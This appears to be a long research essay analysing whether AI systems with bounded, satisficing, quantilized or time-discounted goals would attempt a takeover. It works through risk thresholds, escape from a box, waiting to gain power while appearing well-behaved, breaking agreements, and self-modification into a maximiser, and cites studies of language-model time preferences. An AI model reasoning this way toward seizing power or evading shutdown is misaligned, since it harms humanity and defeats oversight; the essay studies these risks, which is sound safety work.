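Bostrom thinks, in *Superintelligence* (2014), that an AI asked to make exactly a million paperclips, rather than as many as possible, might still never stop, because it can never be entirely certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, or its memory of making the clips may be false. If a million clips are all it wants, another count is always worth a little more to it than halting, so it would go on counting and building better instruments and more computers to count with. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of this part of the book, gives the example with only ten clips. Bostrom calls the general problem *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI redirects most resources to infrastructure for its goal at our expense.

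Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give two more reasons why a goal with a ceiling may still require taking everything. The reasons appear in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. First, an AI may want to defend what it has achieved until the end of time. Second, it may have many preferences, and a single one that can never be fully satisfied would be enough to make it want the rest of the universe. They say that even an AI that cared only about painting a particular car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red and building defences so that nobody could paint it blue.

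All three reasons give an AI some use for more resources. For each reason, we can also work out how much the AI would risk or give up to get those resources.

### Doubt that the goal has been met

Suppose the million-clip AI is 99.9% sure that it has its clips, and that full control of the Earth would make it 99.99% sure. If we count meeting the goal as 1 and missing it as 0, the AI's expected utility is just the probability that it has met the goal. Let f be the chance that an attempt at takeover fails, and suppose that a failed attempt loses everything, because humans would shut the AI down and melt the clips. The AI tries only if

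(1 − f) × 0.9999 > 0.999,

which means that f has to be below about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. An AI would have to be extraordinarily confident to think a war against humanity that safe. A linear AI with a million clips guaranteed and a billion to win would accept any chance of failure below 99.9%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a failed attempt leaves the AI with no chance of meeting its goal. If it would still have a probability r of meeting the goal after failing, it tries when f is below (0.9999 − 0.999)/(0.9999 − r).

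| Chance of meeting the goal after a failed attempt | Highest chance of failure the AI accepts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 0.18% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.8% | 47% |
| 99.9% (failure costs nothing) | Any, short of certain failure |

The lower rows may be more realistic than they look. An AI that has finished its job doesn't need to survive. If the clips are safe in a warehouse and nobody would bother to destroy them, shutting the AI down takes nothing from it, and it risks very little by making even a desperate takeover attempt. An AI with an unfinished job has much more to lose. To deter an AI that has finished its job, humans would have to threaten the clips.

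If a takeover is certain to succeed, f is zero, and any gain in the AI's confidence that its goal is met is enough to favor takeover, even one from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. The AI would then hold back only if some other concern, such as a scruple about harming people, outweighed that gain. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a superintelligence that could easily overpower humanity, so for them this is the normal case.

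An AI usually has easier ways to reduce its doubt, though. Suppose that a recount detects a shortage nine times in ten, independently of earlier counts, and that the AI replaces whatever is missing. One recount would raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, the same level it would reach with full control. After six recounts, the remaining doubt would be one in a billion. A takeover could then add at most a billionth to the AI's expected utility, so it would be worth attempting only if the risk of failure were comparably small. If the goal were *at least* a million clips, the AI could also make a few thousand spares. An AI that takes these easier steps first therefore has less and less reason to take over, unless doing so would involve almost no risk or effort.

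Recounting does not help with an error that every count shares. If the AI has misunderstood what qualifies as a paperclip, or is hallucinating the warehouse, the sixth count will be as wrong as the first. Bostrom's worry about false memories involves such an error. But it isn't clear that a planet full of computers would help much either, since an AI that distrusts its senses has as much reason to doubt that it controls a planet. More thought and better instruments would probably correct some mistakes. Others might leave a fixed amount of doubt, and the AI gains nothing by spending resources on doubt it can't reduce.

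A deadline also helps, because if the task is to make a million clips by midnight, nothing the AI does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded. The AI might still take drastic action before midnight if seizing something would make success more likely. A request for speed doesn't set an end point. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and points out that hoarding resources would only delay the milk. But once the milk arrives, that reason for restraint is gone, and the AI could keep checking indefinitely that it was milk. A repeated task, such as making a million clips every year, gives the AI a different reason for restraint, because any reckless effort to verify this year's clips would endanger next year's.

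### Defending what it has achieved

Some goals have no end date. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that gathers matter and builds defences against distant aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Such threats accumulate over time, whereas the AI can correct a miscount once.

Suppose the clips have a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year (h₁) with modest defences, and control of everything would cut this to one in ten million (h₂). Suppose also that the AI wants the clips to last for T years, cares equally about every year in between, and would lose them if a takeover failed. It attempts a takeover if the chance of failure, f, is below 1 − e^(−(h₁ − h₂)T).

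| How long the clips must last | Chance with modest defences | Chance with full control | Highest chance of failure the AI accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.009% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09% |
| 100,000 years | 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 1 million years | 37% | 90% | 59% |
| 10 million years | 0.005% | 37% | 99.99% |

An AI that wants its clips to last a thousand years is in the same position as the one that was 99.9% sure of its count. If it wants them to last ten million years, it behaves almost like an AI with an unbounded goal, although it still wants only a million clips. I therefore take defence more seriously than doubt as a reason for a bounded AI to want everything, provided that it cares about the distant future as much as the present. If people were the main threat, for instance because they might build a rival AI, the yearly risk could be much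 higher and the table would apply over decades.

The strength of the argument also depends on whether more resources would make the clips safer. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish two senses of power. *Resource control power* is control over things that matter to humanity, such as money, iron or other people's decisions. *Goal robust power* is the ability to get what one wants in many different circumstances. For example, if two people take a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down, she has more goal robust power because she can change her plan. They think a capable AI with a long-term goal would almost always seek robustness, but might not need to control much to get it.

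Their example is an AI that wants to calculate π. They suggest it might do better to ensure there is an economy that can produce chips, improve the designs and recover from disasters than to follow the obvious plan of seizing the chip factories. An AI that ran everything itself would have to foresee every problem, and running the world would take time away from calculating π.

They also suggest that it might seed the galaxy with hardy micro-organisms that calculate π, because these would survive disasters that would destroy a galaxy of computers. That plan avoids taking direct control of anyone's factories, but filling a galaxy with engineered microbes would still be a large effect.

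Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to prefer direct control. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their supplement, they argue that it would favour plans in which other agents make few relevant decisions, and would want its own supply chains and factories, free of human interference. The disagreement is largely about whether people would help the AI more by solving problems than they would hinder it by acting unpredictably. A system not much more capable than people would probably benefit from keeping them around, but one that could do everything they do would have much less reason to. Levinstein and Rushing still estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

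### One preference that never satiates

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their remaining argument with human wants. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but someone with enough air doesn't keep stockpiling oxygen canisters. The wish to make the world better has no such limit. They argue that adding an insatiable preference to a satiable one makes the sum insatiable, so an AI with a thousand easily satisfied preferences and one insatiable preference would still want everything.

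This is correct if the AI adds up its utilities, because the total never stops rising if one part never does. It isn't correct for every way of combining goals. If the AI judged each outcome by whichever of its goals was doing worst, then once the satiable goals had reached their maximum, its overall utility could never rise above that maximum. If it instead put the satiable goals strictly first and used the insatiable one only to break ties, it would take nothing that exposed the satiable goals to any risk, though it would take everything if the risk were exactly zero.

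Even for a sum, we need to know how fast the total rises. Let the AI's satisfied goals be worth 1 in total, and a failed takeover 0. Let k be what the insatiable preference would add if the AI had everything, and let c be the cost of the attempt in the same units, including effort and anything the AI minds doing. It tries if (1 − f)(1 + k) − c > 1, which rearranges to

k > (f + c)/(1 − f).

With a 1% chance of failure and no other losses, taking everything is worth attempting only if it would add about 1% to the value of what the AI already has. If the attempt also uses up 5% of that value, it has to add about 6%. If the chance of failure is 50% and there are no other losses, satisfying the insatiable preference has to be worth at least as much as all the AI's other goals together. If failure is impossible and the attempt uses up nothing, any gain is enough.

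Even a very small preference can matter, because k is the weight on each unit of resources multiplied by the number of units, and that number may be enormous. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars. Suppose the insatiable preference is linear and each star system is worth only a billionth as much to the AI as all its other goals combined. The whole galaxy would then be worth 100 times as much as those goals, and the AI would attempt takeover even if the chance of failure were 99%. For the galaxy to add less than 1%, each star system would have to be worth less than a ten-trillionth as much as those goals. Tests on Earth are unlikely to detect a preference that weak, so this version of the argument is hard to rule out by observation.

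The AI accepts much less risk if the leftover preference has diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of the AI's star systems adds 0.001. This preference never satiates and has no upper limit, but going from one star system to 100 billion takes only about 37 doublings. The whole galaxy therefore adds less than 0.04, and the AI accepts at most a 3.5% chance of failure. A preference that always rises but approaches a ceiling, like the CARA function, can't add more than its ceiling. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that the AI would run large risks for the leftover preference therefore requires that preference to be linear, or close to it.

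People's behaviour fits both possibilities. Levinstein and Rushing imagine a mathematician who would cross the street for an extra $10 million but might not give up a large part of her life to get rich. They add that most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States. On the other side, Yudkowsky and Soares describe asking people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a friendly genie offered to do it and would list any side effects beforehand. The offer is hard to refuse, but the genie has removed the risk, the effort and the unforeseen harm. The example shows that people have some use for enormous power, but it gives little evidence of how much they would give up to get it.

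Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard to satisfy. This seems right. If an AI had 50 goals, each with an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was. But the same reasoning applies to goals that conflict with a takeover, such as wanting people to be honest with it or liking forests. If each goal also had a 5% chance of being one of those, the chance of at least one would again be 92%. Messier goals make an AI more likely to have both a reason to take everything and a reason not to, so predicting whether it would take everything requires some idea of how strong those reasons are relative to each other.

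In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument about sums simplifies a deeper reason that is harder to convey. They think planning has a simpler and more stable structure when it pushes the world in some direction than when it pushes only a little and avoids building anything that would push harder. They describe this as a recurring lesson of research so far, and they predict that a superintelligence would not keep the more limited structure. If they are right, giving the insatiable preference a small weight would offer little protection, because the AI would lose its restraint as it became more capable. Their prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, and it rests on their experience of trying to design restrained agents. The best-known of these designs is the satisficer.

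### Satisficers

A bounded maximiser still looks for the best option, whereas a satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility clears a threshold. Stuart Armstrong illustrates the appeal of satisficing in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) with an agent that values paperclips linearly and has a target of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, its expected number is nine, which meets its target. It doesn't try to fill the universe with paperclips, as a linear maximiser would, or keep recounting its clips, as a bounded maximiser might.

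But the satisficer also accepts some very strange options. Here are three, each with its average number of clips and its average if clips beyond the ninth don't count.

| Option | Average number of clips | Average with a ceiling of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Nine clips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| A 90% chance of ten clips | 9 | 8.1 |
| A 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 clips | 10 | Almost 0 |

The bounded maximiser chooses a guaranteed nine clips. The satisficer may choose any of the three options, including the last, which would almost certainly leave it with nothing. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave this example and thought the bounded maximiser was closer to what people mean by satisficing.

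Suppose the AI is again 99.9% sure its goal is met, but is a satisficer that requires only 95%. It would accept doing nothing, but it would also accept a takeover with a 4% chance of losing everything, since that leaves it about 96% likely to meet its goal. The bounded maximiser would reject this plan, because it accepts at most a 0.09% chance of failure. A satisficer does not need to take everything, but it has no objection to trying, so what it does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. Armstrong agrees that it would need a tie-breaker, which the definition does not supply.

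A satisficer might choose at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the earlier power-seeking theorems to agents that don't maximise anything, including satisficers. Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die at once by running into a ghost or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six orders, and the player chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 5. The player is certain to avoid the ghost in two of the orders and has an even chance of avoiding it in the other four, so death is never more likely than survival. The result requires the agent to be *retargetable*, meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps how the agent treats them. It does not apply to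 an agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever its utilities, because that agent is not retargetable.

This result shows that the tendency to keep options open does not depend on maximising. Like the earlier theorems, it counts the ways of reassigning utilities among outcomes, so we can infer little from it about whether a satisficer with a well-chosen target would take over the world.

Armstrong argues that a maximiser of some utility function does at least as well by that function, on average, as an otherwise identical satisficer, because the satisficer sometimes passes up a better option. So a satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the strategy. If it can easily modify itself, this may be the simplest way to reach the target. Armstrong concludes that, unless we find a very good way to ban such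 moves, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer's only good option is to rewrite itself. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, she can take nine clips or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer, she knows she would take the nine, so her average is 8.5, below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the nine, and her average will be 9. Another commenter pointed out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. That is true, but the strategy she would choose here is the maximiser's.

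Several commenters objected that a satisficer that already meets its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not. I think the objection has some merit. If doing nothing already meets the target, the satisficer is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximiser, which gives us little basis for predicting either. Armstrong's argument is much stronger for a satisficer that is still below its target and finds the work difficult.

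The obvious repairs also have problems. One would require that the AI's expected utility never fall below the threshold in future. Armstrong thinks the AI would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because it could then never receive bad news. Another proposal gives the AI a utility of 1 if its expected number of clips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. That agent would not want to become a paperclip maximiser, because its expected number of clips would then exceed 11. But it is still a bounded maximiser, so the earlier questions about doubt and defence apply to it too.

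In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point by imagining a person who hates unnecessary work and sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind to do all the work. They conclude: "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." A satisficer can therefore be dangerous even if it never changes, because it could build a maximiser to do a job and be satisfied once the job was done, while the maximiser carried on. They also doubt that developers will try very hard to make AI lazy, because hard-working AI is more profitable. They concede that a well-funded international effort could train an AI in environments that penalised it for doing too much, but expect the result to be something like a "surface patch".

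### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative that doesn't depend on the AI being content, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the AI's place, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top portion. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% and a 0.01-quantilizer from the top 1%.

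Suppose one in a billion of the actions in the base distribution is an attempt to seize power. A maximiser that expected the attempt to succeed might choose it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer discards nine-tenths of the distribution, so any action that remains becomes ten times as likely as before. The chance of an attempt is therefore at most one in 100 million, even if the AI values resources linearly and expects to win. Taylor proved more generally that, for any kind of harm, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. She also proved that no other strategy gives a better bound if we know nothing about the harms except their average under the base distribution.

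This at least partly addresses Armstrong's problem. Building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a target, but if people in the AI's position hardly ever do it, the quantilizer will hardly ever do it either.

This approach also limits what the AI can do. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a system that samples once from a model of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because both are improbable for a person. To get a result that only one human attempt in a million achieves, developers would need something like a one-in-a-million quantilizer. In the example above, the chance of an attempt to seize power would then be at most one in a thousand.

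Developers could also undermine the bound without changing the quantilizer, by discarding its unambitious suggestions and sampling again until it produced an ambitious one. If one in a million of the base actions is ambitious, and one in a thousand of the ambitious ones involves seizing power, this filtering alone raises the chance of selecting a power-seizing action to one in a thousand, before the quantilizer ranks anything. Frequent use also adds to the risk. A 0.1-quantilizer with a one-in-100-million chance of attempting to seize power at each decision could reach a total chance of about 1% after a million decisions. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

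In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey argues that quantilizing is the best approach if actions can be much worse than the AI's explicit goal suggests but not much better. If the possible harm is limited, the AI may as well choose the action that scores best on that goal. If actions can be arbitrarily better or worse in ways the goal doesn't capture, only copying the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee. Carey thinks this last case describes a fully general autonomous system, whose actions could have complicated effects far into the future. He leaves open whether quantilizing suits some narrower but still important tasks.

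Nobody has an established way to build a quantilizer, either. Forethought calls training one an open problem in a reply to a comment on its proposal for risk-averse AIs. The nearest common practice may be one mentioned by a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they often penalise it for moving too far from the original model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes its own outputs than the original did. Because it is an average, it can stay small even when a rare output becomes far more likely. A model could raise the chance of an attempt to seize power from one in a billion to one in a hundred and have a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A 0.1-quantilizer has a much higher KL divergence, 2.3, but keeps that chance at or below one in 100 million.

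## Working out how far a time-discounted goal reaches

An AI that wants its paperclips to last ten million years behaves almost like one with an unbounded goal, but only if the last of those years matters to it as much as the first. An AI that discounts time gives later years less weight. Under *exponential discounting*, the standard version, it multiplies the value of any benefit that arrives in t years by

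1/(1 + r)^t,

where r is its yearly discount rate. At a rate of 10%, 110 paperclips next year are worth exactly as much to it as 100 today. The discount factor γ in the power-seeking theorems is the same thing in another form, since γ = 1/(1 + r). A perfectly patient agent has r = 0 and γ = 1.

Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over long periods.

| When the benefit arrives | Value left at 1% a year | At 10% | At 50% |
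|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| In 10 years | 91% | 39% | 1.7% |
| In 42 years | 66% | 1.8% | 1 part in 25 million |
| In 100 years | 37% | 0.007% | Practically nothing |

### Distant space and the Earth

A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. An AI with a 10% annual discount rate would value that star at about 2% of what it would be worth today, and an AI with a 1% rate would value it at about 66%.

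More distant stars are more numerous but take longer to reach. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. If probes spread out in all directions at a tenth of light speed, and every star is worth the same on the day a probe arrives, the total discounted value is 8πρv³/δ³, measured in stars that the AI could have today. Here ρ is the density of stars, v is the speed in light years per year, and δ is the natural logarithm of 1 + r, where r is the yearly discount rate. The total grows about a thousandfold each time the rate falls by a factor of ten. At a 10% rate, all the stars together are worth about a tenth of one star today. At 1% they are worth about 100 stars, and at 0.1% about 100,000.

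Discounting therefore weakens two of the reasons a bounded AI might want everything. One is a small leftover preference that is never satisfied. Without discounting, an AI that valued each star system at a billionth of its other goals would accept a 99% risk of failure for a chance at the whole galaxy. If it discounted at 1% a year, the stars would add only about a ten-millionth to the value of what it already had, so it would accept at most about a 1 in 10 million risk of failure.

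The other reason was defence. Again let h₁ and h₂ be the yearly chances of losing the clips with modest defences and with full control, and suppose that a failed takeover loses them. An AI that discounts at rate r and wants the clips to last forever accepts a chance of failure of up to

(h₁ − h₂)/(r + h₁).

With the earlier yearly risks of one in a million and one in ten million, the AI would accept at most a 0.009% chance of failure at a 1% discount rate, the same as for an undiscounted goal that lasts only 100 years. It would accept much more risk to remove a serious, near-term threat. If people were the danger, and full control would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, the AI would accept up to a 45% chance of failure at a 1% discount rate and about 8% at a 10% rate.

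Discounting does much less to protect the Earth. Its mines, power stations and factories already exist, and an AI could use many of them within months of seizing them. Even at a discount rate of 50% a year, resources it can use after a year keep two-thirds of their value. A patient AI that wants as much as possible would find only a tiny part of what it values on Earth and the rest in space, whereas an impatient one would find nearly all of it on Earth.

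Impatience also affects how the AI would treat the planet. Suppose it could run a region so that it yielded 60 units a year forever, or strip it for 100 units a year for ten years and leave it barren. At a 1% annual discount rate, the careful option is worth 6,000 units and the destructive one about 950. At 10%, they are worth 600 and 614, so the AI would strip the region. The people living there would be worse off under the more impatient AI, even though it would want less of the universe.

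### Early and late attempts

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, weighs the same three outcomes as the takeover inequality: cooperation, successful aggression and failure. He argues that an AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less likely to succeed than a very powerful one, and so has less motive for conflict. With discounting, it also matters when each outcome would arrive.

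Suppose a linear AI could try to take over now with a 50% chance of success, or wait a year and have a 70% chance. Assume that the prize stays the same, that failure is worth nothing and that the AI gains nothing in the meantime. If its annual discount rate is r, waiting is better when 0.7/(1 + r) > 0.5, which means r is below 40%. In general, the AI waits another year if the proportional increase in its chance of success would be larger than its discount rate.

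If the chance kept rising, to 80% after two years, 85% after three and 87% after four, and then stayed at 87%, the best time to try would depend on the discount rate as follows.

| Yearly discount rate | When the AI tries | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Now | 50% |
| 20% | After 1 year | 30% |
| 10% | After 2 years | 20% |
| 5% | After 3 years | 15% |
| 1% | After 4 years | 13% |

AIs that discount the future steeply may therefore attempt a takeover earlier and fail more often. That could be good for humans, who might survive a failed attempt, undo the damage and take more care with the next system. But early attempts could still often succeed, and even a failed one could kill a great many people if the system had access to weapons.

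An early attempt wouldn't show that an AI was impatient, though, because waiting is risky if developers are likely to replace the AI before it can act. With a 20% chance of replacement during the year, waiting gives the AI only a 56% chance of success, and it waits only if its discount rate is below 12%. With a 30% chance of replacement, waiting gives it a 49% chance, compared with 50% now, so even a perfectly patient AI would try now. Growth in the world's resources makes waiting more attractive. If they were growing by 30% a year and there were no danger of replacement, the AI would wait at any discount rate below 82%.

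Discounting can also make a takeover less attractive if the benefits arrive slowly. The linear paperclip AI from earlier would get 500,000 clips if it behaved and a billion if it won, so it attempted takeover at any chance of success above 0.05%. If it had to spend ten years fighting and rebuilding before it got the billion, that threshold would rise to 0.13% at a 10% discount rate and 2.9% at a 50% rate. The threshold would reach 51% only if the AI halved the value of a benefit for every year of delay. Moderate impatience therefore does little to deter a linear AI with so much to gain.

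The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* hold however patient the agent is, but which options count as powerful can depend on its patience. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that greedy agents may tend to gather power that is useful in the short term, while far-sighted agents may tend to gather power that is useful in the long term.

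For example, suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. The first has five exits, each leading to a place where the agent stays forever. The second has two exits, one leading to such a place and the other to a corridor with ten more exits to such places. Rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A very impatient agent cares only about the best reward it can get on the next step, which averages 0.83 from the first room and 0.67 from the second. A very patient agent cares about the best place it can eventually reach, so the second room offers it more power, with an average of 0.92 compared with 0.83 for the first.

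Turner's thesis also proves that, when γ is exactly 1, staying put is as power-seeking as any other action. A perfectly patient agent loses nothing by waiting, as long as its options remain open. A patient AI might therefore behave well for a long time while it gained power, and its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

### Promises and threats

An AI that discounts the future at 10% a year would value a promise of $1 trillion in 100 years at about $73 million now, whereas an AI with a 1% rate would value it at about $370 billion. Shulman suggests that humans could reduce the risk by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by successful aggression. For an impatient AI, such commitments would have to pay out soon, however generous and credible they were. One advantage is that humans wouldn't have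 to convince the AI that they would keep their word far into the future. If they promised a fixed payment every year forever, the first 50 years of payments would make up more than 99% of the promise's value to an AI with a 10% rate.

Threats lose force in the same way. At a 10% rate, a punishment ten years away has only 39% of its full weight. The AI's own promises would also be less reliable. Suppose an AI gets 10 units a year, starting next year, from an agreement that leaves humans some territory, and could get 150 units at once by breaking it. At a 1% rate the agreement is worth 1,000 units, so the AI keeps it, but at a 10% rate it's worth only 100, so the AI breaks it. However, breaking the agreement might also give the AI access to distant space, which could easily be worth more than 1,000 units to the patient AI, and in that case the patient AI would break it too.

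### Goals that end with a task or an episode

Some goals end completely instead of fading. One example from machine learning is a goal limited to an *episode*, the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith compares AIs that want reward within the current episode with *schemers*, which behave well in training in order to gain power later. He supposes that no AI could take over, or seize control of the process that assigns reward, for at least six months. An AI whose episode ends before then has nothing to gain from a takeover. It would even have an incentive to report other AIs planning one if that earned it more reward before the episode ended. Carlsmith expects such AIs to be generally less ambitious than schemers and less likely to underperform on purpose.

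He adds that this applies less the longer the episode is, and that developers who want AI for long tasks might well train it on very long episodes. The time a takeover needs also varies. If it took six months, an AI with a one-year episode would have half the episode left to use what it had gained. If a more capable AI could do it in a week, a one-month episode would be long enough.

An end date can also make an AI hurry. Suppose its goal lasts for H years, it values each year in power equally, and it faces the same choice between a 50% chance of success now and a 70% chance in a year. Trying now gives it 0.5H expected years in power, and waiting gives it 0.7(H − 1). Waiting is better only if H is more than 3.5, so an AI whose goal ends sooner than that would try now.

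What happens after the end date is harder to predict. An AI that seized a data centre to finish a job by Friday would have no reason to keep it on Saturday, so even a complete takeover might not last. But it would also have no reason to give the data centre back or repair the damage, so the effects could outlast the goal. It would ignore any harm that appeared after Friday, and any systems it had built to help with the job might carry on with goals of their own.

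### When the discount rate changes

Under exponential discounting, the comparison between two dates depends only on the gap between them. An AI that prefers 130 clips in 11 years to 100 clips in 10 years will still prefer the 130 once the 10 years have passed. It also has no reason to make itself more patient, because a more patient version would give up results that it currently prefers.

People don't seem to discount in this way. *LLM economicus?* (2024) cites many studies finding that people discount *hyperbolically*, so that an amount x after a delay d is worth x/(1 + kd), where k sets how steep the discounting is. The discount rate falls as the delay grows. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) also describes *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which separates a bias towards the present from long-run patience. In its usual form, an agent reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate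 by a fixed proportion and then discounts at a constant rate.

With k = 0.5 a year, a hyperbolic discounter values a benefit one year away at 67% of its full value, the same as an exponential discounter with a 50% rate. But it still values a benefit 42 years away at about 4.5%, whereas the exponential discounter values it at almost nothing. This greatly affects how much of space is worth taking. Probes at a tenth of light speed could reach all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way within about a million years. The hyperbolic discounter would value even the last of them at 1/500,000 of a star today, so the whole galaxy would be worth at least 200,000 present stars to it. An exponential discounter with a 1% rate, which seems far more patient over a single year, would value the galaxy at about 100 present stars.

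The hyperbolic discounter also changes its mind. Suppose that in ten years it will have a 50% chance of taking over, and a year after that a 70% chance. Today, it values trying in year 10 at 0.5/6, or 0.083, and trying in year 11 at 0.7/6.5, or 0.108, so it plans to wait until year 11. When year 10 arrives, trying at once is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.7/1.5, or 0.47, so it tries. It therefore acts a year earlier than it would have honestly told people it would, and a year earlier than it expected to.

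A capable AI might foresee this and bind its later self to the original plan, for example by permanently fixing the weight it now gives to each future year. It would then grow more patient over time, because with k = 0.5 the weights fall by a third over the first year but by only about 1% a year after a century. A hyperbolic discounter may therefore stop being short-sighted if it learns to modify itself, much as Armstrong argued that satisficers might turn themselves into maximisers. Constant discounting is more stable in this respect, although training could still fail to instil it.

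### Time preferences in present models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models trade off earlier and later rewards, mostly by offering them hypothetical money. *LLM economicus?* offered models up to $1,000 over delays from a month to 50 years, and found that all of them discounted more steeply than people. More recent work mostly finds that models discount less steeply than people, although the results vary a lot with the model and the test.

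*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a delay of between a month and five years, then calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted their choices. The rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9%. At 3.8%, the star that takes 42 years to reach keeps about a fifth of its value, and at 11.4% about 1%. The choices were fairly consistent, more so in newer models, and changing the user's name made no significant difference. *EconEvals* leaves open whether the rates apply in other settings. The models were also choosing for somebody else, and a sensible financial adviser might use a rate of roughly 5%, so the results are poor evidence of how much any model cares about the distant future for its own purposes.

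*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic discount curve closely fitted the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, which *Utility Engineering* takes to mean that they place considerable weight on future value. If the pattern held in a system with goals of its own, the calculation for the galaxy suggests that this might be a reason to worry. However, the analysis left out models that gave inconsistent answers, and extending a curve from ordinary delays to a million years is very speculative. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not respond to delay and reward in the regular way that normative discounting requires.

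The clearest evidence that these preferences are unsettled comes from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026). On a standard questionnaire, the models tested discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. The questionnaire measures delays in days, so $100 in a year would be worth between about $39 and $63 today to the models, compared with about $17 to the human group. The models' discount rates are still far steeper than those in *EconEvals*. When asked to reason step by step, a small model became more biased towards the present, while a somewhat larger one became more patient.

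They also tested whether models respect a deadline, which a goal limited to a task would require. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, in some cases with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. About half the time, Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, picked the sum that would arrive too late, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, were right at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models did this by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A developer therefore couldn't assume that a time limit would shape a weaker model's choices.

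A model's time preferences can also be changed after training. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a direction in Qwen3-4B's internal activity linked to its preference between short-term and long-term options. Adding to the activity along that direction raised the relative odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times, and they could also shift the model toward short-term answers. Pushing too hard made its writing worse. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, got some reasoning models to choose later rewards by giving them future-oriented prompts. They also report that the models that reasoned correctly about time took a future-oriented view when deciding for themselves as AIs.

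## Comparing a sure share with a gamble for everything

Even a patient AI with a use for everything may prefer a small share it can count on to a gamble for the whole. Shulman, who weighed cooperation against aggression in his 2010 paper, also suggested that if nobody can build robustly safe AI, people could still build systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy. A year later he and Anna Salamon, both at MIRI (then the Singularity Institute), proposed building AI systems with risk-averse preferences (MIRI 2014).

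### Salamon and Shulman's proposal

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a 2011 conference talk, Salamon described an AI in a box that thinks it has an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe. If it tries and fails, humans catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward, which her slide showed as a lollipop. An AI that valued resources linearly would want more than 80% of the universe to stay in the box. But if the AI wanted only the lollipop, cooperating would give it everything it wanted, while escaping would give it only an 80% chance of that.

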